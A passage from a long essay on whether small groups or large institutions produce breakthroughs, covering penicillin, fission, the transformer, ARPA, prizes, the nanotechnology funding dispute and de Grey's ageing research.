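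They could not have built a bomb with that equipment. A bomb needed either plutonium, which only large nuclear reactors could produce in useful amounts, or uranium-235. Uranium-235 makes up one part in 140 of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. Gosling (1999), in *The Manhattan Project*, notes that one of the instruments available in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram. At that rate, separating 50 kilograms in a year would have taken more than a billion instruments.

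The American government built huge separation plants and reactors instead, and used both materials in its bombs. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that the project had 125,310 employees at its peak, and estimates that, because of high turnover, about half a million people worked on it during the war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total cost at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Only 4% of that went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, which was still more than twice what the United States spent on penicillin factories.

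No small group could have done this programme's work. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all had scientists who understood fission, but none had a bomb when the war ended. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, after an effort that by some estimates employed about 600,000 people.

### The transformer

Before 2017 most translation networks were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. Each step depended on the previous one, so adding processors did little to speed up training. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a method called attention, which lets the network draw on every word of the original sentence and give more weight to the most relevant ones.

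Eight researchers, nearly all at Google, then removed the recurrent part and built a network around attention. They called it the transformer and described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017). For each word, the network calculates how relevant the other words are and combines information from them in those proportions. During training it can do this for every word at once, which suits chips that perform thousands of calculations in parallel. The team trained its best translation model for three and a half days on eight graphics processors, which would have cost roughly $1,000 to rent. A university laboratory could have afforded this final training run, though not necessarily all the experiments that led to it.

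"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, was mainly about translation. In 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory with rich backers, trained a transformer to predict the next word in a large collection of books and then adapted it to other tasks. By 2020 it had built GPT-3, which was about 1,500 times larger and could attempt many new tasks after seeing a few examples. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, later said that GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, had cost more than $100 million to train. Google, Meta, Anthropic and others also built large transformers.

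Without that spending, the transformer would probably have remained a good tool for translation and other narrow tasks. People could guess that much larger models would gain broader abilities, but someone had to fund one to test that guess.

### Which stage was the breakthrough

The table gives the approximate people, money and years at each stage. The figures for discovery and for the Oxford work leave out salaries.

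| | Discovery | Proof that it could do the job | Large-scale version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Penicillin** | 1928–29: Fleming and two assistants, on a hospital laboratory's budget | 1939–41: about twenty people at Oxford, with grants worth about $12,000 | 1941–45: hundreds of researchers and 21 companies in the United States; nearly $30 million for 14 factories |
| **Fission** | 1938–39: four scientists, on ordinary laboratory budgets | 1942: Fermi's first controlled chain reaction, by a team of several dozen inside the Manhattan Project | 1942–45: about half a million people and $1.9 billion |
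| **Transformer** | 2017: eight authors and about $1,000 of computing for the best model | 2018–20: OpenAI, whose GPT-3 paper had 31 authors; several million dollars to train GPT-3 | From 2022: several companies with thousands of staff; over $100 million to train one model, and billions for computers |

All three cases support small groups if the breakthrough is the discovery, and institutions if it is the large-scale version. The proof is the most useful stage to compare, because it gives other people good reason to invest in an interesting result. In the penicillin case, the proof has the best claim to be called the breakthrough. Fleming did not know that he had found a practical drug, and the American companies joined because Oxford had shown that he had. The Oxford researchers chose the subject themselves and had little money, so on this reading the case supports small groups.

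The discovery of fission was itself a breakthrough. Physicists had not expected it, and within weeks of hearing about it they were discussing chain reactions. The bomb was a second achievement, and the credit for it belongs to the state. The transformer is the hardest case to classify. "Attention Is All You Need", a paper by eight people, supplied the design, but the surprising result was how much a very large model could do, and only a well-funded laboratory could have shown that.

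The cost of showing that an idea works explains much of the difference. The Oxford team could test penicillin on eight mice, but Fermi needed hundreds of tonnes of graphite for his chain reaction, and OpenAI needed millions of dollars' worth of computing. A small group can take an idea much further on its own when a convincing test is cheap.

Like Bednorz and Müller at IBM, most of these small groups worked inside institutions. Florey ran a university department, Hahn directed an established research institute, and the transformer researchers had Google's salaries and computers. None of these three cases supports the strong claim that outsiders can make a technology work while richer rivals are far behind.

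### Whether someone else would have found it

The modest claim is that a small group finds something the programmes would not soon have found. Whether this is true depends on how easily others could have made the same discovery. The best evidence comes from simultaneous discovery, when people who don't know of each other's work find the same thing. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 cases. Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?* that people usually infer from such cases that once an invention is close to existing knowledge, several people are likely to think of it.

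In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so only those made once need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries without knowing about his. Merton (1963) also complained that for forty years scholars had kept rediscovering that multiple discoveries exist, without developing the idea.

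A list of multiple discoveries shows that they happen, but not how often, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million papers for them. They used the disruption index to find papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations, and counted these as multiple discoveries. They concluded that breakthroughs usually come as multiples. The method is indirect, though. Two papers can displace the same earlier work because each improves on a different part of it, and in that case neither team could have substituted for the other.

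Li and colleagues also found that multiples have a long-tailed distribution, in which a few discoveries have very many finders. In Merton's model, the number of finders varies only by chance around one average. Suppose that, without its first finder, an idea would have had an average of two other finders within ten years. If every idea had that same average, about 14% (e⁻²) would remain unfound after ten years. But if half the ideas had an average of four other finders and half had none, the overall average would still be two, and about 51% would remain unfound. So even if multiples are common, a particular discovery may have depended on one person.

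Others would probably have discovered fission soon, because several laboratories were already producing it. A member of Fermi's group recalled in Physics Today (1989) that Swiss researchers had reportedly seen the large electrical pulses from splitting atoms and blamed a faulty detector. He thought fission could easily have been discovered in 1935. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might be breaking apart, but neither she nor anyone else tested the idea.

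Yet in the same history, good laboratories missed fission for more than four years while it was happening in their own equipment. Pearson (2015) argues in *On the belated discovery of fission* that finding it even two years earlier would almost certainly have changed the Second World War. Hahn and Strassmann may have brought the discovery forward by only months, but months could matter a great deal in 1939.

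The researchers who invented the transformer were probably replaceable too. Attention was already well known, and a month before their paper, five researchers at Facebook published a translation network that also processed words in parallel, using a different method. But LLMs based on another design might have been less efficient. When OpenAI researchers compared transformers with recurrent networks in 2020, the recurrent networks fell behind on longer passages of text.

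Fleming is the strongest case of an irreplaceable discoverer. His mould was rare. Of 1,000 related strains in an American government collection, only one other made penicillin. Nobody is known to have independently discovered the drug in the ten years after his paper, and both the Oxford and Dutch teams started from his paper. But other researchers were already finding antibacterial drugs. The German company Bayer released one in 1935, and in 1939 René Dubos in New York extracted another from soil bacteria, though it was too toxic to inject. Without Fleming, doctors would probably have had a different first antibiotic some years later.

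Multiple discovery favours institutions less than it may seem to, because the second finder can be another small group, as when Charles Hall and Paul Héroult separately discovered how to make cheap aluminium. It mostly undermines the belief that progress depends on one genius. It would refute the modest claim only if the other finder were in a large programme.

### The ARPA model

If small groups are good at finding ideas but cannot afford to develop them, a funder might try to give them large sums without taking over their work. The US Defense Department founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now called DARPA) in 1958. It has about a hundred programme managers, mostly scientists and engineers who stay for three to five years. A manager proposes a goal and must convince the agency's leaders that it is valuable and might be achievable. The manager does not need approval from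 a panel of outside researchers, which removes one source of the Machiavelli effect that Hall described. But a good idea can still fail if no manager takes an interest in it.

The manager then pays universities, companies and small teams to work towards the goal, often by competing methods. The manager pays in phases, and a team that misses a milestone may not get the next payment. The programme usually ends after a few years.

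The agency's best-known success is the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran the agency's computing office, got $1 million for a network to connect distant computers. By his account, it took a conversation of about twenty minutes. The network used packet switching, which breaks messages into small blocks and sends them separately. Paul Baran in California and Donald Davies in Britain had invented the method independently. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, had been unwilling to build Baran's version. A small team at an engineering firm built the switching computers for ARPA, and the network connected four sites by the end of 1969.

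The model does not always work. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme, which aimed at machine intelligence. The programme produced useful hardware and software but came nowhere near that goal. It had capable managers and plenty of money, but the ideas and computing power it needed did not yet exist.

Governments still like the model. DARPA's budget was about $4 billion in 2025, and ARPA-H, a newer American agency for health research, had $1.5 billion. Britain's version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, started work in 2023 with £800 million. Parliament barred ministers from closing it for ten years so that it could survive a few early failures.

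### Focused research organisations

Some useful projects are too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a start-up. Such a project might need twenty engineers for five years to build a tool or dataset that will be free to everyone. Students and professors have little reason to do this work, because they need papers in their own names. Adam Marblestone, Samuel Rodriques and others proposed the focused research organisation to fill this gap. It is an independent non-profit with one technical goal, a full-time staff of perhaps ten to thirty, and a budget of typically $20 million to $50 million.

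A founder proposes the goal, and a philanthropist or government decides whether to pay for it. The money covers the whole project, so the staff do not have to keep applying for grants. After about five to seven years the organisation is supposed to close, become a company or pass its work to a permanent institution.

Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up these organisations, launched the first two in 2021. One of them, E11 Bio, wants to make it much cheaper to map the connections in a brain. In 2025 it reported a method of labelling neurons with combinations of proteins, which made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. The team demonstrated this on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, roughly one part in 50,000 of the whole. The tool is real progress, but the team has not yet shown that it can map a whole brain at an affordable price.

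By 2025 Convergent Research had helped start about ten such organisations. That December the US National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a plan to fund similar independent teams. The oldest organisations are only now reaching the end of their planned terms, so there is little evidence about how well they wind down. The model also requires somebody to know at the start what to build, so it would have suited Heatley's work on extracting penicillin better than Fleming's accidental discovery.

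### Prizes

A prize sponsor chooses a result and does not have to judge the people or their methods, so an unknown inventor with a strange idea can win on the same terms as a famous laboratory. The sponsor pays only if somebody achieves the result, and can withdraw the offer when the deadline passes.

The inventor still has to pay for the attempt. In 2004 the aircraft designer Burt Rutan's company won the $10 million Ansari X Prize by flying a reusable, privately built craft to the edge of space twice within two weeks. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had spent about $25 million on the project. Twenty-six teams entered, so with equal chances each would have won less than $400,000 on average. The prize attracted far more spending than it cost the sponsor, but most of the teams would never have got their money back.

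A later contest offered too small a reward for the task. In 2007, the Google Lunar X Prize offered $20 million to the first private team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back pictures. The organisers extended the deadline several times, but the prize expired in 2018 without a winner. One of the finalists, the Israeli group SpaceIL, continued its project, and its lander crashed on the Moon in 2019 after the group had spent about $100 million.

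Sponsors still offer large prizes. In April 2025 the X Prize foundation awarded $50 million, the largest share of a $100 million competition, to Mati Carbon, a company that spreads crushed rock on farmland to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Other current prizes reward progress against ageing, and the ARC Prize rewards new methods in AI. For all of these prizes, the sponsor must be able to describe success in advance. In 1934 nobody could have offered a prize for discovering fission, because hardly anyone thought it was possible.

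## Nanotechnology: the dispute over federal money

People could describe an assembler decades before anyone could hope to build one, whereas fission took physicists by surprise. K. Eric Drexler outlined the idea of an assembler in a 1981 paper and made it famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. From 2000 the US government spent billions of dollars on the National Nanotechnology Initiative, but no one has built an assembler. Drexler and his supporters blame the way the government spent the money. Some of their critics think the chemistry is too hard, and others doubt that the programme was ever about assemblers.

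### Drexler's proposal and two ways to reach it

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which machines would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot so that a bond forms only there. In the "nanofactory" he later described, the smallest devices would join molecules into tiny parts, and conveyors would carry the parts to larger devices, which would assemble them into products big enough to use. These products could include another nanofactory.

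Drexler reasoned that a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion about a million times as often, so a factory made of such parts would be about a million times as productive for its weight. He calculated that each device could perform roughly a million reactions a second with very few errors. According to Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022), J. Storrs Hall and the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas separately estimated that mature nanotechnology could rebuild every building, road and vehicle in the United States in a week.

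One route to such machines is positional assembly, which starts with instruments that can already move things precisely. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman imagined a pair of mechanical hands that would build a pair a quarter of their size, which would build a smaller pair, and so on. Fourteen rounds would shrink a ten-centimetre hand to less than a nanometre. The scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), invented in 1981, offered a shortcut. It moves a fine probe over a surface and measures the tiny current between them, and the probe can also push or pick up single atoms.

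The other route starts from biology. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that link amino acids into proteins by following genetic instructions. A human ribosome adds about two amino acids a second, some 300 times as fast as a laboratory synthesiser. Drexler pointed out in a 1981 paper that proteins already work as motors, pumps and cables. If chemists could design new ones, they could build simple machines that work in water, then use those to make a second generation from harder materials that would work without it. DNA, which also folds and sticks together predictably, could supply the first parts instead.

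### From "atom by atom" to 100 nanometres

Officials planning the National Nanotechnology Initiative wrote about the ability "to work at the molecular level, atom by atom". Once it was running, the initiative defined nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. This definition covered assemblers, which would be about that size, but it also covered fine powders for coatings, nanotubes made in bulk, and much existing chemistry and materials science. Anyone who wanted to work on assemblers now had to compete with all of these for funding.

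The change has two common explanations. One is that officials were frightened by "grey goo", Drexler's phrase for self-copying machines that escape and consume the living world. The other is that researchers in other fields noticed that there was money for anything with "nano" in its name. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) explains that the initiative coordinated the spending of separate federal agencies and did not award grants itself. A proposal that one agency turned down could therefore, in principle, go to another.

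The clearest sign of deliberate exclusion comes from a 2003 bill in Congress to expand the initiative. The bill called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was feasible and, if so, a timeline and research agenda. Late in the process, somebody changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without machines to guide them, something chemists had already achieved. Adam Keiper, writing in The New Atlantis in 2004, reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The association's president publicly mocked the idea that there had been a plot.

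Keiper thought the change was especially unfair because Drexler's vision had helped win support for the bill. One congressman had spoken of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication", which fits Drexler's vision better than it fits products like stain-resistant trousers. That is good evidence of what some politicians hoped for, but it doesn't show that the chemistry would work.

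### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley was the most prominent scientist who thought an assembler would not work. He was a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. He was also a leading advocate of federal nanotechnology funding, and he credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in the subject. In 2001 he argued in Scientific American that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms taking part in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space because they would be made of atoms themselves, and that the atoms they carried would stick to them.

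*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the letters the two men then exchanged. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a whole molecule, and the molecule's own bonds would keep most of its atoms in place. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could try another position or another molecule, or aim for a different structure.

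Smalley then agreed that something like an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular reaction, could do precise chemistry. But he now argued that enzymes need water, and that a machine that works only in water can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, replied in *Is the Revolution Real?* that chemists had known since 1984 that many enzymes work in solvents without water, and that a few even act on vapours. This refutes the claim that enzymes need water, but it doesn't show that anything resembling an enzyme could build silicon or diamond.

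Smalley's last objection was better. Pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, he wrote, but usually not the one you want, and he had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Drexler thought the list would be long, and he could cite calculations. In one of them, a tool lowers a carbon atom onto a diamond surface, twists 90 degrees to weaken its hold on the atom, and pulls away, but in 2003 nobody had tried this in an experiment.

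Baum also noted that Smalley feared talk of dangerous machines would turn the public against nanotechnology. Smalley therefore had a reason to want assemblers to be impossible, just as Drexler had a reason to want them to be possible. Neither motive is evidence of how long the list is.

### The 2006 review

The change to the 2003 bill did less damage than Keiper expected. Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, only about self-assembly, but the council's committee decided to also look at molecular manufacturing and held a workshop with experts in February 2005.

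The committee found that self-assembly works for materials and fairly simple devices, but has no way of correcting mistakes. The more parts a structure has, the more likely at least one is wrong, so beyond some level of complexity almost nothing comes out right. Building complicated structures would require a way to steer the parts and repair errors.

The National Research Council was respectful but noncommittal about Drexler's proposal. His arguments used accepted science, but the committee found them hard to judge without experiments. A computer model can show that a structure would hold together without showing how to make it. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which turned out to be right, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate the machines he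 proposed would be, or which research path would lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory with experiments.

### Whether the money displaced the goal

According to Keiper, who wrote on the subject for The New Atlantis, no federal money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology by January 2010, or even to the basic experiments that the council wanted. This may be slightly overstated. Bostrom had earlier conceded that a small part of the budget was relevant to assemblers, and other work on moving atoms might count, depending on the definition. But nobody seems to have identified a federal programme that followed the council's advice.

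Drexler (2004) had already offered an explanation for this in *Nanotechnology*. In his account, the prospect of machines that build with atoms made the word "nanotechnology" exciting, and specialists in unrelated fields then used a broader definition to share in the excitement and funding. Finally, leaders of this coalition tried to exclude the original idea from nanotechnology because they worried it would alarm the public. Hall treats the case as an example of his Machiavelli effect.

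The relabelling certainly happened, but it is much less clear that it displaced anything, because there was no assembler budget for other scientists to take. Without support from chemists, materials scientists and industry, Congress might have spent nothing on nanotechnology, which would have left Drexler's idea no better off. His complaint is stronger as a claim about a missed opportunity, because agencies had hundreds of millions of dollars a year and could have paid for a few experiments on assemblers without noticeably reducing anyone else's funding.

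Dexter Johnson, a technology journalist, doubted that money was the obstacle. In IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?*, he argued that if Google and NASA would pay during a financial crisis for Singularity University, which taught people about the future that assemblers might bring, an experiment should be able to find sponsors too. He also noted that Philip Moriarty, a physicist in Britain, had obtained money for experiments in the area, while Freitas and his colleague Ralph Merkle kept publishing long theoretical works.

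Moriarty's case is strong evidence against the view that the field was closed everywhere. The comparison with Singularity University is weaker, because funders who like the idea of a technology may not want to pay for its slowest stage. A sponsor can see the result of a summer of lectures within months, but an experimental programme may need expensive microscopes and ten years of work before it places a single atom.

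Richard Jones, a physicist who worked on nanotechnology and advised a British funding agency, rejects the whole story of visionaries robbed by conventional scientists. *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (Jones, 2011) describes nanotechnology as a political and social project that governments and businesses assembled from existing fields. Colloid chemists, chip makers and materials scientists had their own histories and goals before the word became fashionable. Jones agrees that money encouraged them to adopt the label. But he thinks Drexler's 1986 book contained few details a laboratory could have used, and he points out that Britain had a nanotechnology programme in 1988, twelve years before the American one.

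In a reply to Keiper, Jones added that the United States did only between a quarter and a third of the world's nanotechnology research, so a dispute in Washington can't easily explain why nobody in China, Japan or Korea built an assembler. This is the best argument against the displacement theory. But Jones also says that the American initiative prompted similar programmes abroad, so foreign officials may have copied its priorities and left out the same research.

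### Placing atoms without the initiative

University groups kept improving their control of single atoms, mostly for reasons unrelated to assemblers. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a one-atom layer of hydrogen and used the probe of a scanning tunneling microscope to knock off selected hydrogen atoms. Another substance could then react only at the gaps. In the early 2000s Australian researchers who wanted to build quantum computers used the method to put single phosphorus atoms into silicon at chosen sites, and physicists later made transistors that depend on one atom. But the added atoms arrive in gas molecules that hit the surface at random angles, and the method has worked precisely for only a few elements.

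Freitas and Merkle wanted to do the placing mechanically. Their ideas reached the laboratory through Nanofactory Corporation, which the computational chemist Damian Allis joined in 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought the company in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science* on Allis's website, Somewhereville. For years the staff filed patents instead of publishing papers, according to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). Their first experimental paper appeared in August 2025.

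Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, then described the company's main technique. In an ordinary STM, researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the tip of the probe are arranged, so they can't repeat a reaction reliably. The company reversed the arrangement. Its probe ends in a broad, flat patch of silicon, which is the building site, and the surface below holds scattered "tool" molecules that stand upright on three legs. To place carbon, the researchers go through these steps:

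1. They move the probe over a tool molecule, which acts as a sharp tip and produces an image of the building site.
2. They use a voltage to remove two hydrogen atoms from the site and an iodine cap from the tool, which exposes a reactive pair of carbon atoms.
3. They line up the carbon pair with the gap, switch off the voltage, and bring the two surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking a new image after each step.
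4. When the carbon has bonded to the silicon, they pull back. The carbon's bond to the tool breaks, and the pair stays on the building site.
5. They move to a fresh tool and repeat.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method to arrange nine carbon pairs (18 atoms) in an X. They also added carbon to an existing pair to make a four-atom chain. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on silicon without the hydrogen layer, and both added carbon and removed silicon atoms. The table combines results from the three papers.

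| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Placing a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Placing a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Placing a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthening one of the pairs to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthening the other pair too | 27 of 32 | 84% |
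| Removing a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

These numbers bear on Smalley's last objection. On bare silicon, pressing the tool against the surface left carbon there only about half the time, much as he might have expected. The carbon's bonds to the tool and to the silicon are almost equally strong, so it is hard to predict which will break. Preparing the site raised the rate to 93%. To remove silicon instead, the chemists replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the legs. The new tool holds its carbon pair more tightly, and it pulled away a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

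Smalley was right that pushing molecules together is not enough, and Drexler was right that chemists could get the reaction they wanted by choosing the molecule and the site, without water or an enzyme. But the reliable reactions so far involve only hydrogen, silicon and pairs of carbon atoms on one kind of crystal, and Drexler's machines would need many more.

The results also call for some caution. They all come from one company, and the paper on placing carbon had not passed peer review when Future Timeline (2026) reported it in June. The researchers identify what they have made by comparing images with simulations, a reasonable but indirect method. They did most of the work at 4 K (−269°C), although the redesigned tool also worked at 77 K.

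### How far this is from an assembler

At the rates in the table, the four steps that make two neighbouring four-atom chains would all succeed about 70% of the time (0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84), which is impressive for eight atoms. A longer job would be much less likely to succeed because errors multiply, as the National Research Council's committee warned. Even at 97% a step, a hundred steps would all succeed only about one time in 20. An even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake would require a failure rate below one in a million. The unbroken run of 163 silicon removals is far too short to establish such a low rate, since a tool that failed 1% of the time would have about a one in five chance of producing it.

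Correcting mistakes would help a great deal, and Blue and colleagues have begun to do this by using the tool to pick up stray silicon atoms. Speed is a separate problem. If each placement took an hour, a million placements would take 114 years, while Drexler's devices were supposed to make a million in about a second.

### Proteins and DNA

The biological route had much richer supporters, because medicine can use a new protein long before anyone builds a factory with it. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington made a protein with a shape unknown in nature. Baker, whose backers include the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. In 2025 his group reported new enzymes that split a common type of chemical bond. In the enzymes they examined, the atoms were on average within a tenth of a nanometre of their designed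 positions.

DNA nanotechnology began in the early 1980s in the laboratory of one chemist, Ned Seeman. In 2006 Paul Rothemund, at the California Institute of Technology, introduced DNA origami, which uses some 200 short strands to fold a long strand of viral DNA into almost any flat shape about 100 nanometres across. In 2018 researchers in Munich made a DNA arm that an electric field could turn, and by 2022 a group at Harvard had joined more than a thousand separately folded pieces into structures about two micrometres wide. Progress since then seems to be mostly in manufacturing. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an anonymous newsletter and so a weak source, lists rules from the University of Texas at Austin for folding origami faster and with higher yields, and software for designing the larger structures.

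A DNA structure two micrometres wide contains hundreds of millions of atoms, compared with 18 in the company's X. But DNA is floppy, it normally works in salty water, and its designers can choose where each strand goes but can't place individual atoms wherever they like. Jones thinks machines of that size ought to work this way. In water, everything at that scale is soft and constantly jostled, and cells make use of the jostling, whereas tiny rigid gears would have to resist it. If he is right, the biological route may lead to excellent medicines and sensors but never to Drexler's nanofactory. Drexler expected it to lead in stages to more rigid machines. Adam Marblestone, one of the people behind focused research organisations, has supported a project to find out whether it can, using a molecular printer with a DNA frame that would lay down small synthetic bricks.

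### Institutional failure or a hard problem

The lack of an assembler is weak evidence that institutions fail, because the problem looks very hard even for people who believe in it. CBN Nano Technologies had committed staff and a clear goal, and it still took more than eight years after the 2017 purchase to publish the placement of a few carbon atoms. An American programme that started in 2004 might well have reached that point a decade sooner, but it would then have faced the same errors, slow microscopes and short list of reactions. Hall's estimate that a serious effort on both routes could produce real nanotechnology within a decade now looks far too optimistic.

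American funders do seem to have made the smaller mistake of leaving the question untested. Works in Progress calculates that if nanotechnology had even a 1% chance of doubling the world's output, bringing it forward by a year would be worth about a trillion dollars. Calculations like this can justify almost any grand promise, and they hold only if the money would actually speed up the technology by a year. But the 2006 committee was asking for something much cheaper, experiments to test the theory. The federal nanotechnology budget was heading for $1 billion a year, and 1% of that would have paid for $10 million of experiments annually.

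The paper on placing carbon has 47 authors, so this was not a case of a small group succeeding where institutions had failed, either. According to the paper, Freitas and Merkle helped conceive the work and raise the money, which came from the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government's Strategic Innovation Fund. A few theorists had kept an unfashionable idea alive for decades before a company and a government in another country paid to test it, which shows why it helps to have more than one funder. This history fits the modest small-group claim fairly well, though other laboratories had similar microscopes and might eventually have tried something similar.

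Neither the strong claim nor the central part of Drexler's plan has support here yet. The company's chemists still make their tool molecules by ordinary synthesis, whereas in an assembler the machines would have to make the tools.

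## Life extension: charities, companies and public institutes

Drexler's supporters blamed public funders for neglecting assemblers. Aubrey de Grey has made a similar complaint about ageing research since the early 2000s, when he worked in the genetics department at Cambridge. His case is easier to check than Drexler's because he dated his forecasts, estimated what the work would cost, and later ran a large experiment on mice. Meanwhile, universities, public institutes and some very rich companies pursued their own ideas.

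### Repairing damage instead of slowing it

De Grey (2006), in *Modest and dramatic human life extension*, considers several ways to postpone ageing. One is to attack a supposed main cause, such as free radicals (reactive molecules), but he sees no evidence that any single cause dominates. Another is to develop drugs that imitate hunger, since underfed mice live longer. He expects little from this because hunger seems to add roughly six months to a year in every species studied, which is a lot for a mouse but very little for a person. He would rather let damage happen and then repair it.

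De Grey (2005), in *Resistance to debate on how to postpone ageing is delaying progress*, starts from the fact that people function well until middle age, although damage builds up in their tissues throughout life. The body must therefore tolerate some damage. If doctors could periodically remove enough of it, they could keep it below the harmful level without redesigning human metabolism, which nobody understands well. He compares this to bailing out a leaking dinghy, which takes no more technology than plugging the hole.

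He calls the plan Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS. Senescence is the biologists' word for ageing. In *Time to talk SENS*, de Grey, Ames and colleagues (2002) argued that existing or foreseeable biotechnology could reverse every major category of damage. By 2005 de Grey listed seven:

| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Lost or shrunken cells | Stem cells, growth factors and exercise |
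| Senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay in the body and harm their neighbours | Kill them |
| Changes to DNA that cause cancer | Stop all cells from renewing the ends of their chromosomes, so that tumours cannot keep growing |
| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy | Put working copies of 13 genes in the cell's nucleus |
| Waste inside cells | Enzymes from microbes that can digest it |
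| Waste between cells | Get the immune system to remove it |
| Chemical links that stiffen tissue | Drugs that break the links |

De Grey thinks the first treatments could work without being very good. He estimates that halving the damage in people who would otherwise have about 25 years to live would make them 15 to 20 years younger biologically. They would then age at about half the usual rate and return to their starting point after 30 years. By then doctors should have better treatments and could rejuvenate them again. He calls the rate of progress that keeps patients ahead of their remaining damage "longevity escape velocity". These patients would still die in accidents, but he thinks they would live for more than 1,000 years on average. The average would be about 1,000 years if their annual risk of death stayed at one in a thousand, roughly that of a young adult today.

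The weakest step in de Grey's argument is the assumption that treatments would keep improving. He cites powered flight and computers, which he says improved relentlessly after the first breakthrough. But airliners are no faster than in the 1960s, and each round of treatment would leave behind the damage that had proved hardest to repair.

### Why he wanted donors to pay

In 2005 the National Institute on Aging, the main American public funder of this research, received about 3% of the National Institutes of Health's budget. De Grey reported that only a tenth of its money went to the basic biology of ageing. That was 0.3% of the NIH's roughly $28 billion, or about $85 million a year. He thought even this money mostly paid for the wrong work. Many senior researchers had entered the field when nobody could realistically hope to postpone ageing, so they wanted to understand it more than to stop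 it. Funders also favoured projects that were sure to produce papers.

He later added a motive close to Hall's Machiavelli effect, arguing in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the Dominance of Bad Strategy in Aging Research* that the field stuck with drugs that alter metabolism partly to convince funders that their earlier bets had been good. He thinks companies are no better. His present charity, the LEV Foundation (for longevity escape velocity), argues in *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* that investors want quick returns and that nobody can patent a combination of old drugs, which leaves philanthropy as the source of funding.

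The comparison of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's scientists with other prizewinners gives some support to the idea that freer funding changes what researchers attempt. But one failed application doesn't fit de Grey's picture of cautious public funders. LEV Foundation helped five European organisations apply for a European Union grant that required at least 4 out of 5 on each of three criteria. According to the charity's *Progress at LEVF* (2025), the proposal scored 4.25, 4.5 and 3.75, and fell a quarter of a point short on the third partly because an evaluator thought it lacked "radical novelty". De Grey could reply that a funder looking for novelty will also neglect the dull work of testing known treatments together, but that is a different fault from being afraid of risk.

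### What other gerontologists said

Huber Warner, who had run the NIA's programme on the biology of ageing, and 27 other specialists attacked de Grey's plan in *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (Warner, Anderson et al., 2005). They objected that none of his proposed repairs had ever lengthened the life of any organism. They also accused him of presenting proposals without evidence as though they were scientific ideas, and told him to apply for public grants like everyone else.

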